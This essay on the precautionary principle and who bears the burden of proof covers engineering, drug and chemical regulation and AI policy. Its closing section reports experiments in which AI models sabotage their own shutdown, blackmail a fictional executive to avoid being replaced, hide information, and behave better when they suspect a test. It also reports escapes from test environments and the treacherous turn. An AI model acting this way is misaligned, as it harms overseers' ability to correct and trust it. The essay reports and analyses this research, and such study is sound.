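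Suppose the rule applies to any harm that somebody can imagine. We would then have to redesign the batteries because they might explode, and also not redesign them because the new design might poison people. To avoid this inconsistency, the standard of knowledge has to rise. Suppose the rule now requires laboratory tests that show the mechanism of harm. Engineers have made old cells overheat in a laboratory, but nobody has any such evidence of poisoning, so the rule supports only the redesign. If a cheap fuse would work as well, efficiency requires the government to fit the fuse. Steel chooses the least demanding standard that gives consistent advice, so people don't have to wait for an explosion in somebody's home.

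Requiring stronger evidence answers Manson and Sunstein whenever the evidence is stronger on one side. If there is equally good evidence that the precaution would be disastrous, raising the standard won't distinguish between the two dangers, and the rule doesn't determine whether to take the precaution.

Another difficulty is that the precautionary principle is hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves results that show this for two plausible formulations of the principle. Suppose a hospital laboratory adds one in a trillion to the chance of a terrible pandemic. A rule that never lets ordinary benefits outweigh such a risk would close the hospital. If the rule sometimes allows it, it has to specify how much benefit is enough, and it then starts to resemble the cost-benefit analysis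 it was supposed to replace.

### The case for going ahead

The philosopher Max More proposed a proactionary principle in opposition to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He argues that they should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits people would lose, and keep any restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

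Steel could accept much of this, but More starts from a different observation, that nobody understood the most useful inventions very well when they were new. He infers that people who restrict a technology usually underestimate what they are giving up, so c in the model is larger than it looks. This is a good point about inventions such as the laser, but people who don't understand a technology can't foresee all its harms either, so L may also be larger than it looks.

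Steel uses history to argue the opposite. He says that delay over emerging dangers has often led to lasting harm, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation, or only a mild measure such as a warning label on saccharin. But the cases people collect are not a fair sample, as the count of false alarms showed, so neither More nor Steel can settle the matter by citing them.

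Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, rejects placing a strong burden of proof on either side, because it can lead to extreme conclusions. He would compare expected values, as the battery model does, and thinks this still justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world. His approach avoids deciding in advance which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. But it needs at least rough probabilities, and people find these the hardest thing to agree on when a danger is unprecedented.

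### The pistol in the arms factory

Some warnings come with no probability at all. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the term mere possibility argument for one that draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen. It has this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

There is also a positive version, in which B is good and people should therefore do A. Hansson's examples come from nanotechnology, where critics warned of mind-control devices and enthusiasts promised devices that would clear arteries. Each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played it down in its own.

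The mere possibility of danger is sometimes reason enough to act. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger as a joke. Someone says, "You never know, it can be loaded." The visitor has no reason to think that it is loaded, but he should still put it down, because he would give up only the joke by doing so.

Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ, because the devices might prove toxic after many years of use. This argument has the same form but is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. A mere possibility of harm can settle the question when there is no possible benefit to weigh against it, which is rare with a technology that somebody wants to build.

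Anyone can invent endless arguments of this kind. Almost any action could, for example, start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore warns against considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, or choosing the ones that suit an opinion we already hold. He proposes two tests.

The test of alternative effects is to check whether an action that might cause harm could just as plausibly lead to something good that is at least as important. For example, critics have worried that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which could prevent wars if countries that know what their rivals are doing are less likely to fight. A critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute,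 but he values the test because it makes both sides state their assumptions. If the good and bad possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out, and neither is a reason to go ahead or to stop.

The test of alternative causes is whether B is just as plausible without A. Some people feared a "nano divide" between those who could use nanotechnology and those who couldn't. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including the ones that would get the money if nanotechnology didn't, so this is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. Some promised benefits also fail the test. Nanotechnology might give us a cheap way to desalinate seawater, but so might biotechnology, and until someone outlines how it would work, the hope is a reason to support research in general.

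People can also use a mere possibility to reject reassuring evidence. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* examines a case from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping an advanced AI in a sealed simulation and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that a dangerous AI might behave well until its release, a possibility he called the treacherous turn. Danaher compares this reply to the argument of some religious philosophers that God may have reasons for allowing terrible suffering that we can't understand. In both cases, things may not be as they seem, and no observation can rule that out.

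If Bostrom is right, the chance of a survivable example, q, is low because the machine would hide the problem until it was too late. That would be a strong reason to act early. But the possibility of deception makes good test results worthless only if a dangerous system would pass the tests as often as a safe one. That depends on how well the system can deceive and how well testers can catch it. Danaher thinks the argument could either discredit the warning or strengthen it, and asks for clearer standards for what counts as possible.

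### Particles in the stratosphere

People can check the warnings that survive these tests against Hansson's four signs that a vague danger deserves attention: asymmetry of uncertainty, novelty, a lack of limits, and interference with a complex system. In his example, a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it, and bridges are not new. But Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one everywhere, even if biologists had answered every specific worry, because it might have effects that nobody had thought of.

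Most real proposals are less clear-cut than the bridge or the worm. One is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Suppose an opponent says only that this could have catastrophic effects on the climate.

The test of alternative effects weakens the argument, because the particles could also prevent a catastrophe, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Some evidence supports this possibility. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. The opponent therefore needs a more specific argument.

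One specific worry is that the particles would disturb rainfall. The test of alternative causes weakens this worry too, because global warming disturbs rainfall on its own, and an opponent of spraying would have to show that the particles would make things worse. Another worry passes the test, because the danger can arise only if somebody has started spraying. If people sprayed for decades while carbon dioxide built up, and then a war or an economic collapse made them stop, much of the warming that the particles had hidden would return within years.

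The four signs give a mixed result:

- **Asymmetry** is open to dispute. Spraying adds a new source of uncertainty, but continuing to warm the planet is very uncertain as well.
- **Novelty** is partial. Volcanoes have done something similar for a year or two at a time, but nobody has observed the effect of doing it continuously for fifty years.
- **Limits** are missing in space, because the particles would spread around the world. The particles themselves fall out within a few years, but the rebound means that people couldn't safely stop at once.
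- **Interference** with a complex system is certain, since changing the climate is the purpose.

These answers support strong caution about a programme that would last for decades. They are much weaker reasons to oppose computer simulations or an outdoor test that releases a few kilograms of particles, because their effects would have clear limits. Opponents of small tests usually argue instead that research makes full use more likely, which is a prediction about politics that needs its own evidence.

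### Pascal's mugging

Comparing expected losses can go badly wrong when the possible loss is enormous and the probability is tiny. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe unless a passer-by gives him ten pounds. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he can and will do it. One trillionth of a quadrillion is 1,000, so refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the passer-by should apparently pay. If the passer-by decides that the chance is a million times smaller, the stranger can multiply the number of victims by a billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which Pascal is the victim.

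Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. One answer is that the claim should become less believable as the stranger raises the number, because the power to kill a quadrillion people is much more extraordinary than the power to kill ten. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, he gains nothing by naming a bigger one. Hansson's test of alternative effects also helps. The stranger might instead kill the people only if he gets the money, or another magician might punish anyone who pays. The passer-by has no better reason to believe the stranger's threat than to believe either of these alternatives.

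A warning about an unprecedented danger is a mugging only if its force comes entirely from the size of the loss, though doubters sometimes say that all such warnings are muggings. In the battery example p was 5%, and nobody calls it a mugging when an engineer reports a 5% chance of an explosion. Someone who says that a technology has a 5% chance of killing everybody may be wrong about the 5%, but people can examine the claim. Someone who concedes that the chance is one in a trillion, and then multiplies it by the number of people who might ever live, is much closer to the mugger.

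### Is there a probability small enough to ignore?

A simple defence against the mugger is to ignore every risk below some fixed probability. Sandberg considered this in *My adventures in demonology* but doubted that anyone could say what that probability should be.

One suggestion was to draw the line at a one in 10 billion chance of destroying the world, because the expected number of deaths is then less than one. But an experiment with a 50% chance of killing a chemist also has an expected number of deaths below one, and she would still want to avoid it. If future people count, the same reasoning would put the line at 10⁻⁴⁶, because on one of Bostrom's estimates extinction would prevent more than 10⁴⁶ possible lives. People would then have to investigate almost every story anyone told them. Sandberg also cites the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argues that other ways of setting the line,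 such as comparing a risk with natural ones, don't work either, and that the line will stay vague.

People can also get round a fixed line by dividing a risk into pieces. Suppose the line is one in a million, and a laboratory plans 100,000 experiments that each have a one in two million chance of starting a pandemic. Every experiment is below the line, but the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is about 5%. The regulator would have to apply the line to the whole programme, and somebody would then have to decide what counts as one programme.

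In practice people have to ignore most tiny risks, and a boundary between risks to ignore and risks to take seriously can be useful even if it is vague. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. A one in a trillion chance is low enough to ignore in almost any decision, if the estimate is reliable, and a 1% chance of extinction clearly isn't. Most disputes about new technologies concern warnings whose probability might fall on either side of the boundary, and for those the useful question is how much time and money it would take to find out more.

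### From study to prohibition

People can respond to a warning with measures that demand more or less of them, though much of the argument so far has treated acting as a single choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall thinks a precautionary principle should match the strength of the remedy to the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat. He adds that people should require less evidence for a remedy if they are likely to learn more about the danger from it.

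This gives an order in which each response needs more support than the one before:

| Response | What it might mean for the batteries | Support that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Ageing some cells quickly in a laboratory | A specific mechanism that nobody has refuted |
| Monitoring | Fitting temperature sensors and collecting reports | Some evidence for parts of the mechanism |
| Reversible limits | Installing only a few thousand for the first five years | Good evidence for the parts, or a test that shows the mechanism |
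| Prohibition | Banning the design | Strong evidence of grave harm, and no cheaper measure that would work |

In this model, study is often worthwhile because it can make a survivable example more likely to appear in time. Suppose that q is 50%, so waiting has an expected cost of 25.5 million and acting now costs 10 million. For 1 million, a laboratory offers to age the cells quickly, which would raise the chance of a survivable example in time to 95%. Paying for the study and then waiting has an expected cost of 4.45 million, less than half the cost of acting now. Because research is the cheapest way to get an example, it makes little sense to demand an example before paying for research.

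Reversible limits are preferable for a reason that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in 1974. When people expect to learn more later, an option they can undo is worth more than its immediate benefits, because it lets them use what they learn. Loggers who leave a rainforest standing can cut it down next year, but if they cut it down now, nobody can put it back. This usually favours caution. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so a government that delays cutting emissions is doing something it can't easily undo. But a limit can also be hard to reverse if the engineers who understood the technology have left for other jobs.

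The order depends on how burdensome each response usually is, which can change. Prohibiting something that nobody wants to do imposes very little burden, so it may need less evidence than an expensive monitoring system. The order also depends on people being able to study the danger without causing it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria put prohibition first because a single escaped organism might be impossible to recall.

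## Who has to prove what in law and engineering?

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because then whoever bears it loses. Requiring that a danger be demonstrated puts the burden on whoever warns of it, while the Wingspread statement puts it on whoever wants to go ahead. Legislators and engineers have used both rules for decades.

Suppose companies invent 1,000 new substances, of which 50 are dangerous, and laboratories can test only 200. If the makers have to show that a substance is safe, the 800 untested ones stay off the market, and people go without about 760 harmless products. If a regulator has to show that a substance is dangerous, the 800 go on sale, including about 40 dangerous ones. The rule also affects how many substances get tested, because a company will usually pay for tests if it can't sell a product without them, but has little reason to otherwise.

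### Medicines and industrial chemicals

In the United States, a company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. It added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress put the burden of proof on manufacturers only after people had been harmed, but the rules then covered medicines that hadn't yet hurt anybody.

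The 1938 rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, received the application in 1960 and kept sending it back because the evidence of safety was poor. Doctors didn't link the drug to birth defects until late 1961. If Kelsey had needed an example of the harm to refuse the application, American pharmacies would have been selling thalidomide for about a year by then.

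A company can show that a medicine is safe without proving that it can't do harm. Companies test a drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, and then usually on hundreds or thousands of patients. If 3,000 patients take it and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators also accept known harms when the benefits are greater, as they do with many cancer drugs.

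The rule does harm that is hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

Congress chose nearly the opposite rule for industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them untested. To order tests, the EPA generally had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, but the evidence for that would often have come from the tests themselves. It could also order tests if companies made a chemical in large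 quantities and many people or much of the environment was exposed to it. In either case, the EPA had to write a formal rule, which took two to ten years.

Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, described the results to Congress for its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In more than thirty years, the EPA had required tests for about 200 chemicals and restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. By then, about 80,000 chemicals were in use. Perhaps nearly all were harmless, or perhaps the EPA couldn't find out which ones weren't. We can't tell which from the small number of restrictions, because we would expect it in both cases.

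Companies were also introducing about 700 new chemicals a year. They had to notify the EPA first, but 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data, so officials estimated each chemical's danger by comparing it with chemicals that had similar molecules. The act did require companies to report any data suggesting a substantial risk, but a company that had never tested its product had no test results to report.

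The European Union's REACH law, which took effect in 2007, puts the burden of proof on companies. They have to supply information on the effects of any chemical they make above a certain volume, and they need permission to keep using the most worrying ones. Stephenson favoured moving American law in this direction, but he acknowledged that tests can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and might discourage research. About half of the new chemicals that American companies gave notice of never reached the market, so requiring full tests before manufacture would waste a lot of money. Canada and the European Union reduce this problem by requiring fewer tests on chemicals made in small amounts.

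### Asbestos

In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos causes lung cancer and other diseases but overturned most of the ban.

The act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, but hadn't calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. It had also declined to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known to cause cancer. For asbestos pipe, it expected to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life.

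Some of these objections were reasonable. But the EPA had counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, and asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so a longer count would probably have made the ban look better. The judges also criticised the short period, because they thought the EPA was leaving most of the benefits uncounted and then using those benefits to justify almost any cost.

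Asbestos had killed thousands of workers, so the danger in this case had already been demonstrated. People can still disagree about what to do after a danger is demonstrated, especially if the law requires a regulator to rule out every milder remedy first. By 2009 the EPA had not completed another restriction under that part of the act, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the act a dead letter.

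Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome rule, and it can demand tests by issuing an order. It must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company can start making it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the agency may require a manufacturer to develop new information when there isn't enough to judge the risk, and it must work through existing chemicals in order of priority. The EPA must still show that an existing chemical presents an unreasonable risk before restricting it. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies were still importing, 35 years after its first attempt.

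### Benzene and significant risk

The best legal argument for requiring a regulator to find a risk before acting comes from a dispute over benzene, a liquid used in fuels and solvents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) knew that benzene caused leukaemia in workers who breathed a lot of it. In 1978 it cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, though it had not found that anyone had developed leukaemia at 10. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen was dangerous at any dose unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011), a commentary on an earlier stage of the case, notes that OSHA had said it was impossible to estimate the danger at low levels even roughly.

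In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, whose opinion only some of the majority joined in full, wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk. Without this requirement, an agency could impose very expensive rules to remove a danger that might be tiny.

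Stevens asked for much less than a demonstrated example. He said OSHA didn't have to wait for deaths or reach anything like scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data. He also gave a rough idea of what "significant" meant. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might.

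Justice Thurgood Marshall objected, for the four dissenters, that this makes workers bear the uncertainty whenever nobody can measure a risk. OSHA later estimated that a working life at 10 parts per million would kill far more than one worker in a thousand, and in 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. The outcome gives each side some support, because OSHA could estimate the risk, as Stevens had expected, but workers had waited nine years for protection that they needed from the start.

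### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers usually follow a rule like the one for medicines. Whoever wants to fly a vehicle has to show that it is ready. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, NASA and one of its contractors reversed that rule without deciding to.

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, which had rubber O-rings in their joints to keep hot gas from escaping. Forecasters expected a freezing night. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the O-rings had flown. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. A joint leaked the next morning, and all seven crew members died.

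The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that he and his colleagues had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe, which was the opposite of normal practice. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his recommendation, gave a similar account: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

NASA's managers fairly objected that hot gas had damaged O-rings on a warm day as well. But that evening people compared only the flights with damage. The commission later looked at all 24 earlier flights and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be only about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates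 the evidence, since the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, the pattern was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, though it didn't prove that Challenger would fail.

The space shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, they showed only that the rate of disaster was probably below one in eight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, complained that NASA had treated each flight that survived O-ring damage as evidence that the damage was acceptable. He compared this with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. Suppose we don't know whether a six-chamber revolver is empty or holds one cartridge. A click on the first shot is 5/6 as likely if there is a cartridge as if there isn't, and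 a likelihood ratio so close to 1 should hardly change our minds.

Feynman also objected to how people at NASA described the damage. Gas had once burned a third of the way through an O-ring, and they said this left a safety factor of three. He answered that the O-rings weren't supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant the designers didn't understand the joint. He found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

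In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how careful people came to accept the damage. When engineers first found it in 1981, it was a departure from the design. They analysed it and found reasons to think it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. They then expected similar damage, so it no longer alarmed them, and slightly worse damage needed only a little more explanation. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She thought managers had followed their usual practice of asking for numbers, which nobody had for the engineers' worry about the cold, rather than knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

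This is a problem for the demand that a danger be demonstrated, because the damaged O-rings were small examples of the danger and people took them as reassurance. Someone who asks for an example should therefore decide beforehand what would count as one. Otherwise, each survivable failure may only raise the standard the next one must meet to count as an example.

### Can a court stop an experiment?

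NASA at least had earlier launches to examine, but a judge deciding whether a new kind of experiment is too dangerous may have no record at all. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, considers what courts should do in that position, using the Large Hadron Collider as the main example.

Courts can generally stop an activity that endangers lives, but they haven't been consistent about how much danger is too much. In 1946 an American appeals court considered a coal mine that might make the ground sink under a railway. It said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would stop almost every activity. In 1997 another American court relied on calculated odds when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe that carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

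Calculated odds are less useful for a collider, because the calculation may depend on what the experiment is meant to discover. For example, the safety arguments about black holes depended partly on whether tiny ones evaporate and on how many dimensions space has. Nobody had observed the evaporation or any extra dimensions, and physicists hoped the collider might reveal them. The EPA had a similar problem when it needed evidence of risk to order the tests that would supply it. With a collider, though, experimenters may be unable to prove safety from established physics alone and objectors may be unable to prove danger, so whether the experiment runs may depend on which side must supply the proof.

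Judges would normally turn to independent experts, but there may not be any. CERN says half of the world's particle physicists use its laboratory, and all five members of the group that reviewed the safety of its collider came from CERN's own theory division. The arguments for safety had also changed. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams calculated that CERN's might.

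Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine the people and the argument instead of trying to check the physics. They would ask whether the experts' careers depend on the answer, and whether the argument is complicated enough to leave room for wishful choices. They would also compare what experts say about their own experiment and about other risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall thought the danger from the collider was negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis she said that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

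This would help a judge decide how far to trust a safety report, but, as Johnson accepts, the collider could be harmless even if every physicist at CERN were biased. A court could also reasonably ask the experimenters for evidence that doesn't depend on the experiment, such as the record of natural collisions.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

California faced the same question about the burden of proof in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that develop the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it in a letter, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

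Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks more than others. Companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, and the companies that rules would affect pay for much of the research. Some effects, such as subtle prejudice in a model's associations, are harder to measure than others. Harms that haven't happened yet leave no evidence of the kind officials are used to.

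Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

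These parallels show that people can use a request for evidence to protect an industry, but not that the danger from AI is real. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. Critics of SB 1047 said that the evidence didn't exist yet. And although the doubters were wrong about tobacco, doubters are sometimes right, as the chemists who doubted polywater were.

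The more useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with an AI system, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information on packets is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

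They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registers of advanced models, risk assessments by independent experts, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute, while the European Union had nine.

Lawyers warn companies not to write down the hazards their engineers notice, since an opponent could use the document in court. A careful company therefore has a reason to keep poor records unless the law requires every company to keep good ones. American chemical makers had the same incentive not to test their chemicals.

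Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, because the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a register, but less so for repeated independent assessments, which take up experts' time and could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

### The case for waiting

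People who want to wait for evidence mostly have a narrower position than the demand for demonstration. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want to adopt "highly committal" policies. That leaves room for less burdensome measures on weaker evidence. (Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't disclose. The complaint is fair, but the argument has to be judged separately.)

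Newsom's veto message was also more moderate than the short quotations from it suggest. He agreed with the bill's sponsor that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. A smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous, so the bill could have given people a false sense of security.

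Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Fraud and hacking are already illegal whatever tools people use. If a chatbot explains how to write a computer virus, the marginal risk depends on how much it helps someone who already has a search engine. This comparison works well for a danger that AI makes somewhat worse, but less well for an unprecedented danger, which may have no existing version to compare it with.

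Waiting can also produce better rules. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom in Western countries, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add new categories for systems that can do many tasks. The proposal also called for training data that was complete and free of errors, which Kretschmer and colleagues think no developer could achieve. Like the imagined 17th-century planners of balloon safety, the legislators were writing detailed rules before they knew what the machines would be like.

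Kretschmer and colleagues would rely more on liability, so that companies pay for the harm they cause. The government then doesn't have to predict how the harm will happen, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to investigate its own product. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the company could afford the damages and someone survives to sue.

The two sides have since moved closer together. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a study of the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended more disclosure, independent assessment and incident reporting. It also said that evidence needn't be limited to harms already observed, noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

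### Laws that require disclosure

The main laws on the most advanced AI models mostly follow this approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise the alarm. Legislators removed an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, but developers must still disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

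New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires similar safety plans and incident reports. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which generally also calls for independent evaluators. The EU's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, which is closer to an audit than anything in the California law.

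Under these laws, officials can ask for information without first showing that a model has hurt anyone. Unlike makers of medicines, developers don't need a licence that requires proof of safety. The European rules go furthest because they require developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them.

Disclosure is useful only if somebody can check it. About 95% of the notices that American chemical companies sent to the EPA contained something they claimed was confidential, and the agency didn't have the staff to challenge most of the claims. California's law also lets AI developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Even a report that can be checked can prevent a disaster only if it describes the danger in time and officials have the power to act on it.

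## What has been demonstrated about AI, and has it settled the dispute?

In 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken out of their test environments and attacked somebody else's computers. Nobody could point to such a case in 2017. In experiments, researchers have also seen models block their own shutdown and blackmail a fictional executive. Nobody has shown a system that could take over a country, let alone kill everyone, so people still disagree about how much evidence the smaller examples provide about the larger danger.

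Doubters seldom say beforehand what would count as a demonstration, so it is usually hard to tell whether an example meets their demand. However, two users in the forum thread of May 2017 did name tests in advance.

The anonymous commenter who asked for "working code" proposed the simulated world with baited escape routes, and expected a system placed in it would neither try to escape nor preserve itself at all costs. They thought this would be safe because the experimenters could run the system slowly enough to watch and understand what it was doing.

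The other user described a program that could reason about computer code, find security flaws in important systems and take control of them. No such program existed in 2017, and this user thought that gave people a head start. The same user linked to a real example, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. It had learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finish the race. The commenter considered this just another bug. They said that a delivery company's computer hacking into military systems and starting a nuclear war would be different, but that so far this was a film plot.

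### Shutdown, blackmail and concealment

Three experiments from 2025 come close to what the commenter asked for. They provide the third grade of support for a warning, in which someone demonstrates the mechanism in a test.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave language models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. The models were able to alter the program that would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model stopped the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still stopped it in 7 of 100 runs.

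Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without a clear priority. When the researchers changed the wording to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. In a larger study that September, Palisade reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of the behaviour but not all of it.

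Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by putting each in charge of a fictional firm's email. The model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they said they knew of no case of such behavior outside a test.

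The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting out a thriller, since it should then have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it recognised the fiction. But the researchers didn't assign the two beliefs at random, so the sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

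In the third experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried to remove the bad behaviour. They measured how often models hid or distorted information that mattered to their task, then trained the models to reason about a written set of rules against doing so. Across 26 tests, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model thinks it is not being tested.

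### The attack on Hugging Face

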